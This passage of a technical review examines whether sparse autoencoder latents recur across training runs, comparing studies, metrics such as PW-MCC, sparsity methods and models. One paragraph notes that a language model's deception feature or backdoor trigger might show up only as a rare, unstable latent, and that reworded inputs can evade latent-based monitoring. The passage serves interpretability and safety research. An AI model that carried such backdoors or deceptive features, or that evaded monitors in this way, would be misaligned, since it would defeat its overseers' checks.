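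where the singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If they extend equally far along $m$ directions and not at all along the rest, the effective rank is $m$. In groups of equal size, the unstable vectors had an effective rank of 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, and the stable ones about 80%.

They next took the few directions that best summarise the unstable vectors of one run, and measured how much of another run's unstable vectors those directions captured. The directions captured nearly as much as the other run's own best directions, and this held as the team increased the number of directions. So the subspace that the unstable latents span recurs between runs, even though the individual latents almost never do.

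But that subspace is much larger than the plane in the example. An effective rank of 59–65% means 450 to 500 dimensions. In a 768-dimensional space, a random vector has on average 0.3% of its squared length in a given plane and 59% in a given 450-dimensional subspace. Two runs would therefore be very unlikely to find the same plane by chance, but large subspaces overlap substantially even when they are unrelated. This makes overlap stronger evidence when it is measured over a few directions than over the whole subspace.

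The team also ran a test that doesn't depend on the size of the subspace. They trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one run, then applied it to a different run. Its F1 score was roughly 0.7 in both, so unstable latents evidently occupy a recognisable region that stays much the same between runs.

### An artificial dictionary with a hidden plane

To check that a shared subspace can produce this pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The team then trained TopK SAEs on this data, using several random seeds. The SAEs recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only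 about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly, but the spaces they spanned were more alike across runs than random subspaces.

Different axes for the same plane probably can't explain the whole result. A similarity threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees on either side, so even three evenly spaced latents would match a random direction in the plane about three quarters of the time. A figure as low as 0.25 suggests that many of the learned vectors also point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mix in other features.

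The artificial data also show that a shared subspace can contain definite features. The plane contained 20 true directions, which the SAEs failed to find. The team partly recovered them by selecting data points on which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracting everything that the other latents explained, and clustering the remainders. The cluster centres were closer to the true directions than the SAEs' decoder vectors were. This method required knowing how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder around the improved vectors didn't improve reconstruction. Still, latents can fail to recur within a shared subspace even when some ways of dividing it up are better than others.

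### Other ways to enforce sparsity, other models and longer training

The share of unstable latents depends heavily on how the SAE enforces sparsity. The following results are for layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents.

| Method | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
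| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
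| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With TopK, allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction but makes the dictionary less consistent. The L1 penalty leaves almost no unstable latents but worsens the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues read this as a trade-off between reconstruction and consistency. The trade-off isn't strict, though, since JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

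The share of unstable latents also depends on the model and layer. In Gemma 2 2B, it was at most about 4% at every layer and dictionary size tested. It was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% with 16,384 latents to 47% with 65,536, though dead latents could account for part of the increase. The masking tests come from layer 7 of GPT-2, where only a tenth of the latents are unstable, so they can't show that unstable latents would be just as weak when they make up nearly half of a dictionary.

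In the main GPT-2 setting, as training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the share of stable latents kept rising slowly. If the plateau is real, too little training doesn't fully explain the remaining unstable latents.

### The same test on a model that has learned nothing

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of similarity thresholds, most of the latents in these SAEs were unstable and few were stable. Automatic descriptions of the latents still often scored well, so the scores did not reveal the problem.

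This agrees with earlier work by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored automatic descriptions of 100 latents per SAE, using a test similar to Paulo and Belrose's. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but differed more clearly in the smallest. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

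A likely reason is that the structure is already in the text. Even a random network gives the same token a similar vector each time, so an SAE can learn to detect that token. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models fired on only one or a few distinct tokens at every depth. In trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

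Paulo and Belrose infer that a single run misses interpretable features, since many unmatched latents have good descriptions. The results above weaken this inference, because a latent may have a good description only because it tracks a particular piece of text, and most of the unstable latents in GPT-2 seem to do this.

In the ICML version of their paper, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend consistency between runs as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The random-weights result supports its use as a null check, because consistency collapses when the model has learned nothing. The result gives less support to its use as a faithfulness filter, because a latent might recur in every run if all the runs share the same error, or if it detects something in the text that the model never uses.

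### Concepts that need more than one direction

Another possible explanation for unstable latents is the structure of the model's own features, rather than SAE training. SAEs assume that each concept has a single direction, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe concepts that need several in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a place's location reduces to two one-dimensional features. A dog's breed reduces to one feature per breed, because a dog has only one breed. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position, and both coordinates are nonzero at most points.

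Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder vectors and found circular representations of the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all at layer 7 of GPT-2. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use such circles to calculate, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday.

They also explain why an SAE wouldn't represent a circle with just two axes. As with the blue square, pressure towards sparsity favours using one latent that points directly at the target over combining two, so the SAE tends to learn many latents around the circle. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all these latents by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so their final positions depend on the seed.

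For a plain circle, this freedom would rarely show up in the published figures. If a ring has at least four evenly spaced latents, every direction in its plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, close enough to count as a match. Only a ring of three, like the one in the earlier example, can go completely unmatched. A concept has to spread over more dimensions to produce many unmatched latents, because neighbouring vectors can then be farther apart.

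In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to manifolds, which are curved surfaces of any dimension. An SAE can capture a manifold with a small group of latents that all help reconstruct every point on it, or with latents that each cover one region. The SAEs they trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B did something in between, which they call dilution. Many partly redundant latents shared each manifold, and reconstructing it took far more latents than it has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others indicated the decade.

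Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds may produce different but equally valid decompositions, because the same surface allows many bases and tilings. They don't test this by comparing runs with different seeds. The freedom to choose among bases and tilings is also only approximate. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a paper on how representations compare between models, points out that an SAE's only exact symmetries are reordering and rescaling the latents, though some freedom can remain within a group of latents that fire together. One tiling could therefore be slightly better than the others.

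The best-known example, the circle of weekdays, may not be continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama 3.1 8B's representation of a weekday around the circle at an early layer. The model's behaviour barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days, as if there were seven separate states. Mentioning a time of day moved the representation by at most 6 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving it halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary text, the representations formed seven clusters with little in between, once the researchers removed the shift that the context gives to all seven days alike.

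If the weekdays form seven clusters, one latent per day is a natural solution, and runs with different seeds should tend to learn it. Gupta and colleagues limit their claim to weekdays, which are discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. Continuous concepts are better candidates for Bhalla's argument, but the descriptions of unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly mention letter patterns and parts of names, not colours, temperatures or dates. Spelling could also have a complicated geometry, but nobody seems to have shown that the unstable latents in GPT-2 tile a manifold.

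### Predicting consistency from a single run

If unstable latents differ systematically from stable ones, researchers should be able to spot them without training dozens of SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried this on layer 3 of Pythia-70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). They used three seeds to train TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents each. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs and as unstable if it had a match in neither. They excluded latents that matched in only one other run or fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens.

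They then fitted a simple classifier to six measurements of each latent from one run: how often it fires, how strongly it fires, how much worse the reconstruction is without it on the tokens where it fires, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder bias, and its crowding. Crowding is the average cosine similarity between the latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. With 64 active latents, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87, meaning it ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. Crowding alone reached 0.82, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone.

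The classifier also works on other models. After training on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.85 on Pythia-160M, almost as high as a classifier trained on that model. On GPT-2 Small it scored 0.77, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the measurements to GPT-2's own scale. Without rescaling, it scored 0.41, which is worse than chance.

They had expected every run to find the isolated directions, while in crowded regions different runs might choose different ones. Instead, latents in crowded regions recurred more often. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that always attract many latents, while isolated latents may be accidents of the starting weights. Another explanation, based on the idea of shared subspaces, is that a crowded region may contain so many directions that another run is bound to have one within the threshold, even if it represents something else.

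Lim and colleagues tested whether crowding produces matches by accident. They rotated the other run's whole dictionary at random, which keeps the distances between its vectors but destroys any real correspondence between the runs. No latent then had a match at 0.7. They also labelled the latents with the closest accidental matches as stable, and crowding predicted those labels no better than chance.

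They next checked whether matched latents fire together. For stable latents, the activations of a match had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of the original, while the second-best candidate reached at most 0.03. The correlation was highest in the most crowded regions, at 0.95, and lowest among the most isolated latents, at 0.87. This is strong evidence that crowded latents do not merely find some nearby direction. But it has little bearing on the latents with no match, which Gerasimov and colleagues use shared subspaces to explain.

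The finding that unstable latents are isolated may be compatible with the finding that they occupy fewer dimensions. GPT-2's dictionary has about 1,600 unstable latents in a region of 450 to 500 dimensions, and more than 8,500 stable ones in about 620. The stable latents could be more crowded simply because there are so many more of them.

Both teams gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes runs easier to match, and that they don't know whether the same latents would recur if the order changed. Stability also depends heavily on the number of active latents. With 256 active per token, only 3% of latents were stable. Most of that dictionary was dead, but even among the latents that still fired, only about 16% were stable.

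### A small average effect can hide an important latent

Masking tests measure the average effect over text, which a rare latent can barely change. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the model's loss on that token by 5, which is a very large change. The average loss rises by only 0.00005. If a few of the 1,600 unstable latents in GPT-2 were like this, masking random groups of them would not reveal it.

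Safety questions are often about rare events. A researcher may want to know whether a model has a feature for deceiving its users, or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. That trigger could be a meaningless string of letters. A latent that detected it would rarely activate and would be tied to surface form, much like the typical unstable latent, so a researcher who kept only latents that recur across training runs might discard it.

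Lim and colleagues' results partly address this, because they measured a latent's contribution to the reconstruction only on the tokens where it fires. That measurement alone predicted consistency with an AUROC of 0.80. If the stable latents make the larger contributions, as seems likely, unstable latents are usually weak even where they are active. But some unstable latents may be strong, and even a small contribution to the reconstruction can matter to the model's behaviour. A better test would remove unstable latents one at a time and measure how the model's output changes on the texts that activate them.

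Rare latents have another weakness that retraining doesn't reveal. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that latents in TopK SAEs can stop firing when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. These failures are concentrated in rare features whose activations are close to the top-$k$ cut-off. Someone who monitors a model with such a latent could miss a reworded example even if the latent appeared in every training run.

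### Matches that differ, and dictionaries that hardly match at all

Stable latents may also differ between runs in how they affect the model's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of matched latents in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer, separately removed that of its match from another training run, and measured how much the resulting changes in the model's output differed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Some failures were to be expected, because the one-to-one matching gave every latent a partner even if the match was poor.

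Li's formula for the difference at the layer itself shows how loose a threshold of 0.7 is. Relative to the first latent's contribution, the squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations over many tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two latents fire in exact proportion, so that $\rho = 1$, but $c$ is only 0.7. The smallest possible difference, at $r = 0.7$, is 0.51. Even then, about half of the squared contribution differs. A latent could have a match in all 95 other runs by Gerasimov's measure and still do something noticeably different in each.

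In some dictionaries, the latents that fail to recur can't all be weak because they make up nearly the whole dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, only 2% of an SAE's latents matched those of the reference under the strict test on both encoder and decoder vectors. After 50 million, 29% did. Yet even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so its unmatched latents must have contributed most of the reconstruction. These results come from SAEs trained on little data, however, and Gerasimov's team found that the unstable share falls early in training.

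Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, found even less agreement in small networks that solve physics equations. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on 128-dimensional activations, using three seeds for each network. After one-to-one matching, only 1–2% of latents had a similarity above 0.7. The average similarity was 0.33 to 0.37, not far above the roughly 0.27 expected for the best match among random vectors. None of the latents were dead, and some had correlations of up to 0.95 with physical quantities. These SAEs also used an L1 penalty, which left almost no unstable latents in GPT-2.

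The networks' only inputs are a position and a time, so their activations lie on a curved two-dimensional sheet, where Bhalla's argument predicts many equally good tilings. A simpler explanation is that the SAEs had too little training, only about 1,200 steps (600 passes over 16,000 vectors in large batches). Patil and colleagues say that the disagreement doesn't undermine their causal results, because removing a latent affects a similarly small part of the solution each time. But they checked this across physics networks trained with different seeds, not across SAEs trained with different seeds.

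Gerasimov and colleagues present the artificial data as proof that shared subspaces can make latents unstable, and acknowledge that there may be other causes in real models. They note that the size and membership of both groups depend on the thresholds they chose. They have good evidence that most unstable latents are weak in TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, but this is less certain where half or more of the dictionary fails to recur.

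## The view that consistency is attainable, and why published figures disagree

Some researchers see the disagreement between runs as a problem that better training can largely solve. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that published SAEs should come with a measure of how well independent runs agree, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, they found an average similarity of about 0.80 between the decoder vectors of different runs. Paulo and Belrose found that runs shared only 42% of their latents on the same model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B. The two papers measure different things, which explains only part of the gap.

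Much of the case for consistency is practical. Describing thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and researchers must repeat it for every new SAE unless they can reuse descriptions from an earlier one. Consistency also matters when someone trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary and its descriptions. Outsiders can't check the descriptions against the data, but a latent that recurs in several runs is at least not an accident of a single run.

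Song and colleagues accept that single runs are useful for exploration, but they want measured consistency before anyone uses a latent to support a claim about causes or safety. They also argue that a circuit is hard to verify if its nodes change from run to run, in reply to researchers who would rather study circuits than single latents.

### An average over matched pairs

Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which they adapt from independent component analysis. For two dictionaries with $M$ decoder vectors each, $a_i$ and $b_j$,

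$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|\cos(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one. The score is 1 if the dictionaries differ only in the order, length and sign of their vectors.

Suppose each dictionary has three latents. The cosine is 0.95 between $a_1$ and $b_1$, 0.85 between $a_2$ and $b_3$, and −0.60 between $a_3$ and $b_2$, and all other pairs are perpendicular. PW-MCC ignores signs, so it equals $(0.95+0.85+0.60)/3 = 0.80$. If signs counted, the best average would be 0.40. Ignoring signs makes sense in independent component analysis, where they are arbitrary, but it can overstate the consistency of SAEs, whose activations are never negative.

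### Why TopK might lead to a unique dictionary

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect TopK runs to agree. They adapt an older theorem about dictionaries that meet the spark condition, meaning that no two different codes with at most $k$ active latents produce the same reconstruction. If two such dictionaries both reproduce a sufficiently varied dataset exactly, with $k$ active latents per example, they can differ only in the order and scale of their vectors.

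TopK fixes the number of active latents, and training reduces the error. For the spark condition, the argument relies on the round-trip property that decoding a sparse code and encoding the result should return the original code. This property rules out two codes with the same reconstruction, because the encoder could return only one of them.

However, a one-step encoder can't have this property for every code when two or more latents can be active. Each latent would have to respond to its own decoder vector and ignore all the others, which would make $W_{\mathrm{enc}}W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ the $M \times M$ identity matrix. The identity has rank $M$, but the product has rank at most $n$, the dimension of the activation space, and $n$ is smaller than $M$. Real SAEs also leave part of the activation unexplained. The theorem therefore suggests why TopK might favour agreement, but it doesn't guarantee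 agreement.

The theorem also requires $k\binom{M}{k}^2$ examples, which is 940,800 even with 16 latents and three active at a time. Song and colleagues ran an experiment with the same number of total and active latents but only 50,000 examples, and TopK still came close to the right answer, so training can succeed with far less data than the theorem requires.

### Artificial data with known features

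In that experiment, 16 known features lay in eight dimensions. The TopK SAE's decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. The 0.63 may be close to chance, because a random direction in eight dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68 with the closest of 16 others, although one-to-one matching lowers this somewhat.

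Across five seeds, agreement between runs rose during training along with similarity to the true features, and both ended at about the same level. Song and colleagues therefore propose PW-MCC as a substitute for the comparison with true features, which is impossible in a real model. The two scores separate when the number of latents doesn't match the number of features:

| True features | Latents | Similarity to true features | PW-MCC between runs |
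|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When there are spare latents, several can fit the same feature about equally well, and which ones are learned can vary between runs. Some of the difference in the first row may also come from averaging, because the similarity to true features is averaged over only the 80 best pairs, while PW-MCC is averaged over all 160 latents. In either case, a low PW-MCC doesn't show that the runs missed the true features.

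Song and colleagues also suggest using PW-MCC to choose the number of active latents. In their artificial data, both scores fall when this number is too low or too high. But Paulo and Belrose found no such peak in Pythia-160M, so the most consistent setting there could still be one that mixes features.

### About 0.80 on a language model

For the main test on real activations, Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each had 16,384 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. They tried several settings for each type and kept the one with the highest final PW-MCC over three runs. TopK and BatchTopK scored highest, with TopK at about 0.80. The team selected settings by the same score it reports, so 0.80 indicates what is attainable rather than what a typical run achieves.

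Latents that fire often agree better between runs:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The team bases its explanation on artificial data in which some groups of features are much more common than others. When an SAE has too few latents for all the features, the number it assigns to a group grows roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group that is twice as common gets about 2.6 times as many latents. Common groups then have enough latents for training to settle on their features, while rare groups have too few, so different runs cover them differently. But frequency leaves much of the variation unexplained, since similarities vary widely within most rows of the table, and Paulo and Belrose found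 many unmatched latents that fire often.

Matched latents with higher cosine similarity also tend to have more similar meanings. A language model described both latents in a sample of matched pairs and rated how similar the two descriptions were from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

### Comparing 0.80 with 42%

An average similarity and a share of latents above a threshold can give very different impressions of the same two dictionaries. PW-MCC also ignores encoder vectors, while the strict test that Paulo and Belrose use applies the 0.7 threshold to both encoder and decoder. Here is an invented pair of dictionaries with 100 latents each, in which both matchings always agree on the partner:

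| Latents | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Passes on decoder alone | Passes on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | No | No |

The average decoder cosine is 0.80, and 80% of the latents pass on the decoder alone, but only 40% pass the strict test. One team could correctly report 0.80 and another 40% from the same results.

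*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* points out that a latent is not necessarily shared just because both matchings give it the same partner. This can happen even when both similarities are moderate, so the share of latents with the same partner in both matchings can be much higher than the share that passes the strict test.

But the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement. If fewer than a third of the decoder cosines were at least 0.7, the average would be below 0.80 even if those were all perfect matches. Song and colleagues also report that 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Their average of 0.80 and their counts for lower similarities together imply that nearly half of all pairs, at a minimum, reached 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's overall average was below 0.72, the figure for latents on which their two matchings agreed. Unless their decoder vectors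 agreed much better than their encoder vectors, their runs really were less alike than Song's.

Paulo and Belrose also trained their SAEs on MLP outputs instead of the residual stream and used twice as many latents as Song. They found that larger dictionaries overlap less, and their figure of 30% comes from an even larger dictionary, eight times the size of Song's, on a much larger model.

Other teams have found averages similar to Song's in Pythia-160M. Nelson and colleagues reported 0.81 for TopK SAEs at layer 12. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found an average cosine distance of 0.200, or a similarity of 0.80, at layer 6. But Nelson's comparison of codes showed that runs with similar dictionaries can still encode the same text differently.

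### Whether TopK or L1 is more consistent

The two teams disagree on which method gives more consistent dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, even at similar sparsity, while Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. Song's paper also cites the 30% overlap as a result for standard SAEs, although Paulo and Belrose obtained it with TopK.

Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK does worse because it is discontinuous. If two latents are nearly tied for the last place among the $k$ largest, a tiny change in the input can replace one with the other, and the reconstruction jumps. This could create more places where training gets stuck. In Song's theory, however, the exact limit on active latents is a reason for runs to agree. Neither team isolated its proposed mechanism in an experiment.

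Dead latents could reverse the ranking without any change in the working latents. Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose raised this possibility in the public discussion of their own paper. Suppose 20% of an L1 SAE's latents are dead and match latents in the other run only by chance, at 0.15, while the rest match at 0.92. Its average is 0.77, below the 0.80 of a TopK SAE with no dead latents. Without the dead latents, the L1 SAE is ahead, 0.92 to 0.80. Song and colleagues found that their standard SAE had more latents in the lowest frequency range, and that these lowered its score.

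The published figures also depend on how each team chose its settings. Song's team kept the most consistent setting for each type of SAE, so its ranking may compare SAEs that differ in sparsity and reconstruction error. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer unstable latents with L1 than with TopK at nearly equal explained variance, but the L1 SAE used almost three times as many active latents.

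That result supports Paulo and Belrose, but it comes from GPT-2, as do their own comparison of the two methods and the earlier reports of high consistency with L1 by Leask's and Braun's teams. Song's main result comes from Pythia-160M, so the choice of model may partly explain the disagreement. The model also mattered when Paulo and Belrose compared MLP outputs with the residual stream. The evidence for L1 is fairly strong on GPT-2, but a general ranking would require testing both methods on both models, with the same rule for counting dead latents.

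### What changes from one run to the next

"Independent runs" can differ in their starting weights, the order in which they see the data, or both. Brzozowski and Chung checked the papers and some of the code, and found that Paulo and Belrose changed the starting weights and kept the order of the data fixed, as did Song and colleagues. The study that introduced archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder vector from the centres of clusters in the data, changed the order of the data but started every run with the same decoder.

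To test how much the starting point matters, Brzozowski and Chung trained ordinary TopK SAEs either from separate random weights in each run or with the decoders in both runs starting from the same cluster centres. Sharing the cluster centres raised the average similarity at the end of training from 0.80 to 0.89 on Pythia-160M, and from 0.57 to 0.93 on DINOv2 with pictures of rabbits. A shared starting point can make the dictionaries look much more consistent even when the architecture and loss stay the same.

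Fixing the data order may also make the results look more consistent than they would otherwise be, as Lim and colleagues warned. In practice, someone who retrains an SAE is likely to change both the initial weights and the data order.

### How a shared offset inflates cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so it is raised when all the vectors lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. Suppose two vectors share an offset of length 3 and each adds a separate part of length 4, with all three parts perpendicular. Their inner product is $3^2 = 9$ and both have length 5, so their cosine is $9/25 = 0.36$, even though the cosine between their separate parts is 0.

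Brzozowski and Chung found almost exactly this in Pythia-160M. The cluster centres of its layer-6 activations had an average pairwise cosine of 0.362. Subtracting the mean activation, which is called centring, lowered this to 0.002. In DINOv2, centring lowered the average from 0.298 to −0.001.

A shared offset also makes a fixed threshold easier to meet. If two vectors have a cosine of $c$ without the offset, they have a cosine of $(9+16c)/25$ with it, which reaches 0.7 when $c$ is only 0.53.

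These measurements come from cluster centres rather than trained decoder vectors. The problem is most serious for methods that start from data points or keep the dictionary close to them. Ordinary SAEs start from random directions, and their decoder bias can represent the mean, so the mean probably has less influence on the figures reported by Song's team and by Paulo and Belrose. Centring the activations before training is easy and would remove the doubt.

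### Agreement at the end and movement towards it

PW-MCC measures how closely runs agree at the end of training. This agreement has two possible causes. Runs may start far apart and move towards the same dictionary, or they may start close together and stay close. Brzozowski and Chung call only the first stabilisation, and argue that it is the better evidence because it shows that the data constrain the result.

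They test for it by measuring the distance between runs throughout training. For ordinary TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, the average cosine distance to the nearest latent in the other run started high and fell to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. For archetypal SAEs with a shared start, this distance was close to zero throughout, so their agreement at the end isn't evidence of convergence.

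By this standard, the ordinary SAEs in the main studies stabilise, though not completely. Song and colleagues' PW-MCC curves rise steadily from different starting weights, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases overlap. The two groups disagree about how far the SAEs converge.

### Whether the runs are too short

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to when dictionaries have stopped changing. Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when dictionaries from different runs were still no more alike than random ones. With TopK, their average nearest-neighbour similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73.

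Liu compares such scores with the score unrelated dictionaries would reach by chance. The final score of 0.73 is 2.44 times this baseline, so the baseline is about 0.30. This baseline is much higher than in larger models because the transformer has only 128 dimensions, and random directions lie closer together when there are fewer dimensions. Without the baseline, a score of 0.30 might look like partial agreement.

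On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, Liu varied dictionary size from 1.3 to 10 times the effective number of dimensions of the activations. With enough training, agreement between runs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline at every size. This suggests that larger dictionaries agree less partly because their training is stopped too early. But in 1,024 dimensions, the baseline for a few thousand latents is only about 0.11, so these multiples correspond to an average similarity of roughly 0.5, which is not close to full agreement.

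Measuring agreement between runs during training can also mislead. When Liu restarted dead latents, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of runs without restarts. The jump likely occurred because common restart methods point dead latents at badly reconstructed inputs, so runs that see the same data would restart many latents in the same directions.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that strict matches rose with the amount of data while the number of optimisation steps stayed fixed. The paper also proves that SAEs trained on a sample and on the full dataset converge to the same features as the data grow, provided that training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. More data reduces sampling noise, but it can't make the dictionary unique if several are equally good.

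Short training can't explain why Paulo and Belrose found less agreement than Song and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Song's team, and their dictionaries were only twice the size. In Gerasimov's experiments, the share of unstable latents levelled off even when training used up to 10 billion tokens. Short training seems to explain very low figures from small experiments better than it explains Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

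### Testing matches by what they do

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training brings decoder vectors from different runs closer together, while agreement in the latents' activations and effects on the model lags behind. It recommends reporting reconstruction, decoder similarity relative to a random baseline, agreement between activations on new data, and a test against known features or effects on the model.

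The matching method also needs testing. Gerasimov and colleagues describe an anonymous 2026 benchmark that compares ways of matching latents between seeds, including cosine similarity and optimal transport, which can spread one latent's weight over several counterparts. The benchmark evaluates a match by whether removing either latent has a similar effect and whether one can replace the other.

Measured agreement between runs can be much higher when a latent is allowed to correspond to several latents in the other run. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares circuit diagrams built from SAEs with different seeds. The agreement score was 0.22 with one-to-one matching and 0.57 when the researchers wrote each latent's vectors as a sparse combination of vectors from the other run.

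The same study then measured agreement on only the part of the first diagram that involved its selected latents. Agreement was 0.85 when the sparse combinations could use every latent in the second run, but 0.47 when they could use only those selected in that run. Much of the remaining disagreement therefore came from which latents were selected, even where the second dictionary contained suitable directions.

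For single latents, Li proposes reporting both the share of matched pairs with a high decoder cosine and the share in which removing either latent has a similar effect on the model's output. In DINOv2, this second share rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Whether two latents count as the same can therefore depend on how much of the model lies between them and the output, and comparing decoder vectors would not reveal this.

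## Which training changes make independent runs agree

Researchers have proposed making SAE runs agree more closely by restricting the weights, changing the training data, or combining the results of several runs. Archetypal SAEs looked much more consistent than ordinary ones, but not when other researchers started the runs from different dictionaries.

### Archetypal SAEs

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the image model DINOv2 with four seeds. After more than 250 million tokens, the average cosine similarity between runs was only about 0.5 when latents were matched one-to-one. They interpret this as roughly half the concepts surviving a change of seed and the other half being new, but the average would be the same if every latent had a counterpart 60 degrees away.

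Older dictionary-learning methods agreed better between runs but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Fel and colleagues wanted both advantages, and borrowed an idea from archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. Each decoder vector has to be a weighted average of data points $a_j$:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

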